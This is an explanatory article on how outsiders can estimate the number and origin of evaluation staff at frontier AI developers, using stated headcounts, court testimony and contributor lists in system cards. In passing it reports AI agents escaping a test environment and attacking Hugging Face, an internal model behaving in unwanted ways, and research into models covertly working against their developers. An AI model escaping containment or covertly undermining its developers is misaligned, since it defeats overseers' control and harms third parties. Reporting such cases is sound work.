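# Estimating how many people work on evaluations at frontier AI developers, and where they worked before

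## Who counts as evaluation staff

Evaluation staff are the employees of an AI company whose main job is to design, build, run or interpret tests of whether its models could help cause serious harm. Most of them work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies do not publish how many evaluation staff they employ or where those people worked before, so outsiders have to estimate both from remarks by company officials, names in technical documents, job advertisements and professional profiles. They first have to decide whom to count, because a strict and a loose definition can give very different estimates for the same company.

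The tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Each one measures whether a model could give serious help with harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or escaping human control. Developers have tied decisions to the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, is the company's written policy on which test results require which safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted its rule that if a model reaches the highest risk level, called Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified matching safeguards and security controls. The framework is voluntary, although the European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt some policy of this kind since August 2025. Developers also publish a system card with each major model, which reports its testing and risks. Some system cards and technical reports include a contributor list, which names the people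 who did the work and sometimes groups them by task.

A safety team works on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), safeguards, misuse policy, or trust and safety, whether or not it runs evaluations. A capabilities team works to make models more able or to build products from them. Evaluation staff need some of a capabilities team's skills to get the best performance out of a model, but they use them for a safety purpose. That makes it useful to know their origin, meaning where they worked just before joining evaluation work: on a safety team at the same developer, on a capabilities team there, or outside the company.

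### What the work involves

No developer publishes a timetable of evaluation work, but most of the steps can be inferred from the tests. A cyber evaluator might begin the week by choosing a task that a real attacker would face, such as breaking into a badly configured server, and building a sealed copy of that server for the model to attack. The evaluator then gives the model tools and instructions good enough to bring out its full ability, because testing a poorly equipped model reveals little about what a determined user could get from it. Next, the evaluator runs the task many times, counts the successes, and reads records of the attempts to see whether the model solved the problem, refused, or found a way around the test. In biology, specialists write the questions and grade the answers. The week may end with meetings to decide whether the result puts the model over a threshold, and with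 writing up the result for the system card.

Evaluation work continues after a model is finished. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. The people who noticed the behaviour may well have worked in a monitoring group, and those who wrote the new tests in a different one. Both did work that could reasonably be called evaluation.

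### Three headcounts, each inside the next

One option is to keep three counts: a core count of members of a dedicated evaluation team, a credited count of everyone credited with evaluation work on a release, and a broad count of everyone in any safety role.

A microbiologist who spends all her time writing and grading tests of what a model can do with dangerous pathogens, on a team set up for such tests, is in the core count and therefore also in the credited and broad counts. An engineer who builds misuse filters for most of the year, but who ran cyber tests for six weeks before a launch and is listed as a contributor under evaluations, is in the credited and broad counts. A policy specialist who decides which requests a chatbot should refuse, and who has never run a test, is only in the broad count.

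Two conventions keep the counts nested. The credited count includes every core team member, even one who joined the week after a release and is missing from its contributor list. The broad count includes everyone credited for evaluation work, even an engineer from a capabilities team who holds no safety role. Evaluation staff in the strict sense, the people whose main job is testing, usually number between the core and credited counts. The core count misses those who work in teams with other names, and the credited count also includes people who only helped for a few weeks.

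### People, hours and movement

A headcount counts everyone equally, however much time they spent on evaluations. A full-time equivalent (FTE) measures staff time instead. Two people working half time make one FTE. Suppose a system card lists 60 people who worked on evaluations, of whom 15 did so full time and 45 spent a tenth of their year on it. The headcount is 60 and the staff time is 19.5 FTE. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as the size of the evaluation staff.

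The gap can be much wider than that. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI software, and three outside researchers later went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit, and their time on site came to six days. If all three were there throughout, that is 18 person-days, or about 0.08 of one person's working year at 230 days a year. Their work away from the building would raise the figure, but nobody outside knows by how much. The researchers also wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. As that practice spreads, headcounts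 and hours worked will not be very good measures of how much testing a company does.

The other distinction is between stock, the number of staff on a given date, and flow, the number who join or leave over a period. A team that starts the year with 30 people, gains 12 and loses 8 ends it with 34. An outsider who compares the two headcounts sees a net gain of four, although 20 people joined or left. Some of the 12 may have transferred from another team at the same company, in which case there was no job advertisement and their professional profiles show no change of employer.

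The difference between current staff and new joiners also matters for estimating where people worked before. "A third came from capabilities teams" could describe everyone on staff on a given day or only the people who joined that year, and the two shares start to differ when a company begins recruiting from somewhere new.

### Cases at the edge

Engineers who build test infrastructure are the most common doubtful case. A cyber evaluation needs isolated machines, software that launches the model hundreds of times, and storage for the results. An engineer who builds these mainly for dangerous capability tests counts as evaluation staff, because the definition includes building tests. But the same infrastructure often also scores models during training, in which case the engineer mainly serves capabilities teams. It is fair to leave such an engineer out of the core count, include them in the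 credited count if a system card credits them with evaluation work, and count them as a fraction of an FTE. Public records do not show the fraction, so any estimate has to use a range.

Researchers who measure general ability for training purposes are harder to place. A training team can use a score on a set of programming problems to check whether its last change helped, and a cyber evaluator can use the same score to judge how close the model is to writing working attacks. The two uses differ in purpose, which is hard to see from outside. The distinction is probably hardest to draw for AI self-improvement, since a test of how well a model does AI research measures both a commercial goal and a recognised danger. A sensible rule is to count the people whose results go to whoever decides on safeguards, and to leave out those whose results only go back to the people training the model. Researchers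 who serve both groups should count as a fraction of an FTE.

Contractors do evaluation work for developers while on another firm's payroll. One such firm is Irregular, which does testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the site's report that Irregular was the source of the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, a supplier was at least partly responsible for how those tests were set up. Staff counts should exclude suppliers' employees, and estimates of total effort should list them separately. A contractor who spends a year inside one developer may describe the job online much as an employee would, so some will be counted as staff by mistake.

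Including outside red-teamers in the count can lead to double counting. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and developers do it with both their own staff and outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, does many of these assessments. Its *Scheming research* lists tests of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, both under system cards. Adding Apollo's testers to the staff of each developer whose model they examined would count the same few people at least twice.

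Fellows are easier to classify, at least in the case of the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and lists safety evaluation among its priorities. TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentorship from OpenAI researchers, but no access to internal systems. They are outside researchers with a grant, so none of the three counts includes them. A fellow on an employment contract who spent six months running tests on unreleased models would count as half an FTE for that year.

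Independent assessors who work inside the company are the newest case, and the one most likely to confuse a count. Until recently developers called in outside reviewers only just before a public launch, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* noted. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quoted the announcements at length, Apollo's agreement was for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. The announcement came in November, but Apollo did not say when the pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

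These six people count as evaluation staff because of the tasks they will do. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. They will work with unreleased models, intermediate versions saved during training, and monitoring records. If all six worked full time, they would contribute two FTE over a year, which could noticeably enlarge a small team.

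Their terms of work look much less like employment. Apollo's researchers may speak only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and they publish their own conclusions, subject to redaction of confidential material. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors has access to the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

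Embedded assessors should be counted under the organisation that employs them. The six people from Apollo work for Apollo, so they belong on a separate line, with a start date once one is known, and not in OpenAI's core, credited or broad counts. The four arrangements also differ in ways that a single total for "embedded assessors" would hide. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an assessor.

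### Why a team's name is a poor unit

Counting evaluation staff by team name would include some people who do no testing and omit others who do a lot of it. At Anthropic, such a count would cover the Frontier Red Team, which the company describes as stress-testing AI systems "to understand the full extent of their current capabilities". But the work on Anthropic's page for the team includes a cryptographic proof system and a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software, neither of which tests a model for danger. Other teams also do evaluations. In August 2025 Anthropic's alignment science team wrote that evaluations of agentic misalignment were becoming a significant focus for it. These tests put a model in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many turns, and observe how it behaves. They measure what a model tends to do more than what it is able to do, but escape from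 human control depends on both, so leaving them out would miss much of the relevant work.

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to "tightly connect capability assessment, evaluations, and internal red teaming for frontier models". Its first list of risks covered individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that replicate and adapt on their own. The team looked like the obvious core of OpenAI's evaluation staff.

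In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed the report, responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber had passed to senior staff within existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed the same report but referred to "staff cuts", which would affect a headcount differently.

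OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. When TNW added the denial on 18 August, it admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that the assignment of biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams was not in dispute. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether this arrangement still counted as a team.

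A count by team name depends on which account is right. Suppose, for illustration, that Preparedness had 20 members in mid-July. If the Financial Times account, as relayed by TNW, is right, the core count falls to zero within days, the credited count at the next release could still be 20, and the broad count does not change. If OpenAI's account is right, the core count stays at 20, with those people spread over three subject areas under separate leaders. If Engadget's "staff cuts" meant job losses, all three counts fall, by a number nobody has published.

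Neither account covers whether these people now spend less of their time on testing, which is the change that would matter most. People who move into a larger team may take on its other work. If the 20 went from spending all of their time on testing to spending half, the headcount would still be 20, but the staff time would be 10 FTE. According to TNW, the person who had run Preparedness stayed at the company and began working on the implications of self-improving AI. That could be evaluation work or another kind of research, and an outsider couldn't tell which from a job title.

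A count that can survive a reorganisation classifies each person by their main work on a stated date and records their team name separately. Reporting lines cannot replace this classification, at least at OpenAI. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that one executive would take charge of both the research and safety teams. Sorting staff by the executive at the top of their reporting line would then group safety researchers with capabilities researchers.

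## Headcounts stated by companies, staff and outside observers

The quickest way to estimate the size of an evaluation team is to find a stated headcount. Figures for safety or evaluation work at frontier developers have come from company documents, a board member in court, staff answering readers' questions and unnamed insiders. They range from two people to about 200, mostly because they cover different groups. None is a count of people credited by name in a document, perhaps because people who describe a workforce from memory think in teams.

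### Anthropic's named teams

The Frontier Red Team has the longest series of headcounts, with three figures that count only the core team. In December 2024 it had "grown to 11 people", according to Ben's Bites, a news aggregator that summarised a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner. In September 2025, *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) put it at about 15 researchers. The CV of the team's head, Logan Graham, provided to the US House of Representatives for a hearing on 17 December 2025, lists "a team of 15 researchers and dozens of external contractors" (Graham, 2025).

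An increase from 11 to 15 would be growth of about a third in nine months, but the figures are too imprecise to establish that. Goldman's number is rounded, so the true one could have been 13 or 17. The Journal's figure was for "people" and the later two were for "researchers", which may leave out operations or policy staff. The two figures of 15 may also not be independent, since Goldman interviewed Graham for her article. The CV's reference to having "built and directed" a team of 15 could mean the team's size on the day of the hearing, its largest size, or its size when Graham last updated the document.

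The contractors could matter more than any of this. "Dozens" means at least 24, so they outnumbered the researchers. If 30 contractors each worked a tenth of the year, they would add three FTE, and if they each worked half the year, they would add 15 and double the team's effort. A developer that employed the same specialists directly would appear to have a far larger team than Anthropic while doing the same amount of testing.

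Fifteen is probably too low as an estimate of Anthropic's whole evaluation staff, because the alignment science team also runs evaluations. The Frontier Red Team does the central work. Goldman describes it as running thousands of tests in high-risk areas, and its results led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The undercount is slightly offset because the team sits in Anthropic's policy division and is explicitly tasked with publicising its findings, so its members spend some of their time on talks and writing.

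When Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it named a lead and nine members. This list is better evidence than a rounded number because anyone can count the names and check them against papers and profiles. The team studies how to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), automate red-teaming, and monitor models for misuse. Most of this work strengthens safeguards rather than measuring dangerous capabilities, so the ten people belong in the broad count, though those who work on red-teaming are close to doing evaluations. Anthropic was recruiting for the team when it published the list, so the count of ten was probably out of date within months.

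beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, which relays an article from The Verge, gives nine people for Anthropic's societal impacts team, whose remit is much wider than misuse. It is tempting to add 15, ten and nine and report 34 safety staff at Anthropic. The sum would mix dates and leave out the alignment science team as well as the larger Safeguards organisation, which builds protections into products and maintains user policies. Anthropic's announcement gave no size for that organisation.

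### OpenAI in court and in the press

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to testimony by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee of the company's board. He was testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sam Altman first took the stand on 12 May 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Hayden Field reported Kolter's figure in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in The Verge's live coverage by Lopatto and Field.

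Kolter said he had in mind the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations; the preparedness team; the alignment team; the model policy team, which writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave; and other teams that carry out investigations. This is a broad and fairly clean count. The core count would be the preparedness team plus the members of safety systems who mainly run tests, but the reported testimony did not give separate figures for them.

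Courtroom testimony deserves more trust than a remark to a reporter, because a witness who misstates a figure can face cross-examination. But Kolter oversees OpenAI's safety work from the board and does not manage the teams, so he probably relied on a number the company gave him. The Verge paraphrased him and did not say whether the 200 included contractors or people who spend only part of their time on safety. OpenAI also had a reason to want a large number, since much of the trial concerned whether its leaders put safety ahead of money.

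Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024 that about 30 OpenAI staff had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and AGI safety is the problem of keeping much more capable future systems under control. The number of staff almost certainly did not grow twelvefold, from 16 to Kolter's 200, in under two years. The two figures cover different work, since AGI safety normally leaves out most work on guardrails, model policy and investigations, which Kolter included.

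Fortune's article quoted a former OpenAI researcher who thought colleagues were giving up on the company. If he supplied the number, he may have defined the group narrowly. The count would be hard to repeat today because OpenAI dissolved two of the teams that did such work in 2024, superalignment in May and AGI readiness in October, and Kolter testified that other teams now do some of their research.

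### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a summary of their work, and a reader asked how big the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were. A team member replied that it depended on where one drew the boundaries, and that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible. The range left out people who work on the safety of current products or on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), so it covers only some of the company's safety staff. It is unknown how many of the 30 to 50 work on evaluations.

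The same researchers said the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to that point, a total increase of about 90%. A group of 30 to 50 in August 2024 would therefore have had roughly 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023. The upper figure of 50 is two-thirds above the lower one, even though it came from someone inside the company who knew these colleagues and didn't have to guess at job titles. Outsiders working from public records therefore have little basis for giving a narrower range.

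*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives no headcount, but it explains that much of the frontier safety work sat within Shah and Farquhar's own team in 2024 and has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". Their team tests whether models can act stealthily or recognise the situation they are in, while a partner team tests for harmful manipulation. A core count for Google DeepMind would now have to pick evaluators out of several teams, and the 2024 range is probably too low for anything except the original two teams.

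xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two sources cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, published by early February 2026). xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot. Its size is therefore the nearest figure to a core count, although preventing harm involves more than testing for it.

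xAI's broad count must have been somewhat higher. The Post described a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, three of whom announced their departures in early December. After a scandal over sexualised images the company advertised new safety jobs. So two or three is a figure for 2025, and anyone who uses it for late 2026 is assuming that none of that hiring succeeded.

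Siddiqui and colleagues contrasted xAI with the "dozens of staffers on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals". This is the only indication among these figures of the size of OpenAI's core team, and "dozens" could mean anything from 24 to 99 people. The size of Meta's teams is also unclear, since the Post did not name the other rivals and none of the other speakers gave a number for them.

| Group | Figure | Date | Who gave it | Type of count |
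|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | 11 | December 2024 | Wall Street Journal, via Ben's Bites | Core |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | About 15 | September 2025 | Goldman | Core |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | 15, plus dozens of contractors | December 2025 | Graham | Core |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Research Team | 10 | 2025 | Anthropic | Part of broad |
| OpenAI, AGI safety staff | About 16 | August 2024 | Fortune | Part of broad |
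| OpenAI, all safety staff | About 200 | May 2026 | Kolter, in court | Broad |
| Google DeepMind, two safety teams | 30 to 50 | August 2024 | A team member | Part of broad |
| xAI, AI safety team | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | Siddiqui and colleagues | Closest to core |

The only fair comparison between companies in the table is Anthropic's 15 against xAI's two or three, because both are roughly counts of core staff for 2025, though the two teams had different duties.

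### Inferring team sizes from published work

When nobody has stated a headcount, an outsider can try to infer one from a team's output. Stephen McAleese did this for the whole field of AI safety in 2022 and 2025. In 2022 he estimated 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety (research and engineering to make AI systems safe) and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he estimated about 600 and about 500.

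For the technical estimate, McAleese listed 70 organisations, 67 of them active in 2025, and assigned each a number of FTE. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, what it had published and who was associated with it, then made what he called an intuitive guess. The active organisations totalled 604 FTE.

For large developers he relied on research agendas and published output, and tried to include only teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 30 FTE for Google DeepMind. That number includes alignment researchers who never test for dangerous capabilities and leaves out most people who build product safeguards, so it is not a core, credited or broad count.

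Readers soon objected. One was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team now had more than 40 people, which would be at least a third more than McAleese's estimate of 30. His estimate was also the bottom of the range that the team member had given the year before. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly, and that his method missed staff who worked on safety only some of the time. A count of credited people would include any of those staff who helped with tests.

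The list also had mistakes in the other direction. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a small research organisation, appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and McAleese agreed that this was an error. If the total included both rows, removing one lowers it by 2% to 7%.

Another objection concerned the estimates for earlier years. The 2025 model assumed that every organisation had had its present staff since its founding, so it counted 30 FTE at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. For 2015 the model gave about 50 FTE, but one reader who had been around the field then remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The assumption does not affect the 2025 total, but it makes growth look slower, so the 21% a year that he calculated for technical staff is probably too low.

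A reader compared McAleese's 2022 and 2025 editions and found that his estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader suspected that McAleese was finding people in each edition who had already been working in the field, in which case the 2025 edition must also be missing some. Correcting for this might raise its total by 50% to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200 FTE. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that the change of model had also raised the older numbers. The change of model accounts for part of the jump, so a correction of 100% looks excessive, though some upward correction still seems right.

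For frontier developers, estimates of this kind are likely to be too low because much of the work is never published. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that most of their team's work on mitigations is unpublished, as is most of its recent experimental work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Evaluators may be even harder to count, since someone whose results go into an internal decision and a short passage in a system card may appear on few papers. McAleese's estimate of 30 is better read as a minimum for technical safety research staff at Google DeepMind in 2025 than as a midpoint, and it gives no figure for evaluation staff there.

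McAleese's estimate also can't be combined with Kolter's. If both had counted the same kind of person, OpenAI alone would have had a third as many safety staff as McAleese listed in technical work across all the organisations he covered, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It is much more likely that Kolter's 200 included many people whom McAleese would have left out.

### Numbers without a speaker

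Some figures have no traceable origin. One wiki lists 650 "safety researchers" at OpenAI, a number that its own check marked as unverifiable. That is more than three times Kolter's figure, although researchers should be a smaller group than everyone who works on safety, and it exceeds McAleese's total for technical safety across all 67 active organisations. Perhaps the number began as a count of a whole research division, or of staff and contractors who moderate content, but nobody can find out without a named source or a date. Glass.ai's estimate of 373 safety staff at four developers at least comes from an identifiable firm that can answer questions about it.

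Repetition makes such numbers look more reliable than they are. If someone copies 650 into an article and drops the warning, a later editor can cite that article in support of the wiki. Repetition causes a milder problem for sound figures. The Verge's item about Kolter's testimony has appeared on copycat websites, and an Australian outlet reran the Post's article on xAI, so a search can return what look like several confirmations of a single claim. The aggregator's line that the Frontier Red Team "has grown to 11 people" could also easily lead a reader in 2026 to mistake a two-year-old figure for a current one.

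Copies of one report should count once, under the date and speaker of the original. A number that can't be traced to an original source should get no weight. Giving it even a little weight to reflect uncertainty can badly distort the estimate when there is so little evidence. A simple average of Kolter's 200 and the wiki's 650 would put OpenAI's safety staff at 425, a figure that no one with knowledge of the company has given.

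## Names credited in system cards and research papers

Outsiders can also count the names in published documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) group people by the work they did. Both models are long out of date, and many of the people have probably moved on, but the lists are still useful because newer documents contain much less of this detail. The lists also show that the total depends heavily on which heading an outsider picks.

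### From a list of names to a count

The first step is to copy every name from the document along with the heading it appears under, since the heading is usually the only clue to what the person did. Software can do most of this, but it makes mistakes. In the GPT-4o credits, for example, a stray comma splits one person's name in two, so a program that separates names at commas counts that person twice.

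Different versions of the same name then need merging. The GPT-4 credits list one person in three ways: with a nickname in brackets, with the nickname as a middle name, and with the nickname in place of the first name. One tester appears by first name only under one heading and by full name under another. Two testers appear twice in the list of testers, so its 64 entries represent 62 people.

Merging names too freely causes the opposite error, counting two people as one. In the GPT-4 credits, an employee and an outside tester share an uncommon surname, so a program that matched only surnames would merge them. Even full names can be ambiguous. In *Seed1.8 Model Card*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) list the contributors to a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and at least three full names appear twice. These could be repeated entries or different people with the same name. Gao and colleagues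 also warn that some of the names are aliases used inside the company, which outsiders are unlikely to be able to match to a paper or a professional profile.

The next step is to remove outsiders from the list. The GPT-4o card names 97 individual red-teamers and ten partners on a reading test in African languages. Including them would more than double the count of 77 people named under the card's two safety headings. The GPT-4 report names 41 outside testers. One of them is also listed as a contributor, under economic impact evaluation, perhaps because this person joined OpenAI partway through or worked for it as a consultant. It is better to mark such a person as doubtful and give a range than to guess.

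The last two steps are to sort the remaining names into types of work by heading, then count distinct people. Adding up the names under each heading would overcount, because some people in these documents appear under five or more headings.

### The GPT-4 credits

OpenAI's GPT-4 report has a block of credits called "Evaluation & analysis" with 19 headings. "Safety and policy evaluations" has 24 names and "Capability evaluations" has 21. Four people appear under both, so the two headings cover 41 people.

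The longest list has 62 adversarial testers, OpenAI staff who tried to make the model misbehave. Thirteen of them are also among the 24 people listed under safety and policy evaluations, so the two lists together have 73 people. Adding capability evaluations brings the total to 85. The whole block names about 128 people.

Most of the 21 people listed under capability evaluations fall outside the definition of evaluation staff. Much of the report covers GPT-4's results on school and professional exams and on standard academic benchmarks, and people who run those tests are measuring how good the product is. The 24 people under safety and policy evaluations come much closer to the definition, but their heading is broader than dangerous capabilities, since the report's safety work also dealt with bias, disinformation and over-reliance on the model. Only one heading is explicitly about weapons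 and national security, and it lists one person.

The credited count for GPT-4 could therefore reasonably range from 24 to 73, depending on whether internal testers count as doing evaluation work. Our definition of the credited count includes them, but few would qualify as evaluation staff in the strict sense.

### The GPT-4o credits

By August 2024 OpenAI had replaced most of the evaluation headings with broader ones. The GPT-4o card has a block called "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", which names four leads and 42 core contributors. One lead is also a core contributor, so the block names 45 people. A separate list near the end of the credits, "System Card Contributions", has 55 names. Twenty-three people appear in both places, so the card names 77 people in all. Capture–recapture can use this overlap to estimate how many people neither list named.

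Both lists include people who may not work on evaluations. Two of the 55 people under "System Card Contributions" also appear under "Legal", and two others under "Communications + Marketing". Removing these four leaves 51 of the 55, or 73 of the 77. One of the two people with a legal credit is also a core contributor in the safety block. This check only identifies people with a second credit, so a lawyer or press officer credited only for the system card would still be counted.

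The block also combines preparedness, safety and policy work. The credits list one preparedness lead and one red-teaming lead, but the core contributors are in a single alphabetical list that doesn't show who belonged to which group. The Preparedness team's core contributors therefore can't be counted from this document, even though the team's name is in the heading.

Searching for a keyword works even worse. The string "eval" occurs in two headings of the GPT-4o credits. One is "Eval lead", which lists a single person under language-model work, beside the leads for pre-training and post-training. The GPT-4 report credits the same person with predicting and measuring general capabilities, so this is very probably a capabilities job. The other heading lists the ten outside partners on the African-language test. The search therefore finds only that one employee and misses all 77 people under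 the safety headings.

| Document | Heading | Distinct people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Safety and policy evaluations | 24 |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Capability evaluations | 21 |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | OpenAI adversarial testers | 62 |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | System card and broader impacts analysis | 42 |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Whole evaluation and analysis block | About 128 |
| GPT-4o card, 2024 | Preparedness, Safety, Policy | 45 |
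| GPT-4o card, 2024 | System Card Contributions | 55 |
| GPT-4o card, 2024 | Either of the two | 77 |

These credits are not good evidence that OpenAI's evaluation staff grew between 2023 and 2024, because the change depends on which groups are compared. The 2024 safety block lists 45 people, 88% more than the 24 under safety evaluations in 2023, but it includes policy and safety training, which had their own headings in 2023. The two system card headings are the closest match, and the number of people under them rose 31%, from 42 to 55. The widest groups shrank 40%, from 128 to 77. OpenAI was growing quickly in those years, and its evaluation staff probably grew too. Matching individual names between the two documents is more useful, because it gives some idea of what the people credited in 2024 had done before.

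### Why a credit is not a job

The same person can be credited for several kinds of work on a release. Of the 24 people listed under safety and policy evaluations in the GPT-4 report, 13 also appear under "Model safety", which is among the credits for training the model, and three have a credit for the flagship training runs. In the GPT-4o card, ten of the 45 people in the safety block are also core contributors to the language model or to its image and audio abilities. One of the ten led the work on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model to read. These people could accurately be counted as either safety or capabilities staff.

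The adversarial testers are an even clearer case. OpenAI credits three people with system administration and on-call support for GPT-4, and two of them are also among the 62 adversarial testers. Those two surely spent most of their time keeping computers running and helped with testing when the company asked for volunteers or had a gap to fill.

Credits also leave out how long people worked. Suppose each of the 62 testers spent two days on GPT-4, and each of the 24 people under safety and policy evaluations gave half their time for six months. The testers would have contributed 124 person-days, or a little over half of one FTE at 230 working days a year. The 24 people would have contributed six FTE, about eleven times as much. These durations are invented, and the real ones are not public, so converting either list into staff time requires an assumption of this kind.

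A system card's date is also only a rough guide to when the people it credits worked at the developer. OpenAI dated the GPT-4o card 8 August 2024, but its leadership credits include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had announced in May that he was leaving. The card covers many months of work, and outside red-teaming alone ran from early March to late June. Counting its names as staff in August would include people who had already left and miss anyone who joined too late to help.

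The credits also leave out some people who helped. Both documents end by thanking every OpenAI employee whom the credits do not mention. Someone had to decide who went on which list, and the GPT-4 report credits one person with that task. Another company, or another person at OpenAI, could have decided differently, so a difference of ten names between two releases may reflect only a more generous policy on credits.

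Despite these reservations, the 23 people on both GPT-4o lists are probably the best candidates for people with a real role in safety testing at OpenAI in mid-2024. They worked on preparedness, safety or policy and also helped with the document that reported the tests. But one of them has a legal credit, and the group must miss testers whom OpenAI listed only once, so 23 is closer to a lower bound for the credited count than to a count of the core group.

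### Which developers still name contributors

OpenAI continued to name people after 2024, but the later lists do not match each name to a task. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025 for two models that anyone can download, has a single list of more than 90 contributors, in alphabetical order by surname. The list includes OpenAI's chief executive, two people credited for legal work in the GPT-4o card and two credited there for communications.

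At least ten of the 77 people on the GPT-4o safety lists reappear on the gpt-oss list. An outsider could use the older lists to infer what these people were working on a year later, and the inference may be right for most of them. But the older lists don't cover anyone hired later, and relying on them carries over old mistakes, since two of the ten have legal or communications credits.

The GPT-5 card also has a long author list, which *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reproduces in its bibliography. About 70 of the names have first names between "Me" and "Ro", so the full list must run to several hundred. It is alphabetical by first name and doesn't give anyone's tasks. It includes someone with a communications credit in the GPT-4o card, so the people listed are clearly not all researchers. The bibliography also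 gets two letters wrong in a surname that the GPT-4o card spells differently, so it is better to take names from the original document where possible.

Google DeepMind lists contributors in its reports on Gemma, its family of downloadable models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Friesen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) orders them alphabetically by first name, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) orders them by surname. The Gemma 4 list includes the head of the company. The alphabetical order does not distinguish people who tested for dangerous capabilities from people who prepared training data. The lists also cover Gemma and not Gemini, the company's flagship model, whose safety tests may well involve different people.

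Meta credits teams in its Muse Spark reports. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists its authors as the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" (MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs) and the AI Security Team. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026, lists the same two teams. Each report names a different contact person, and neither has a contributor section in its table of contents.

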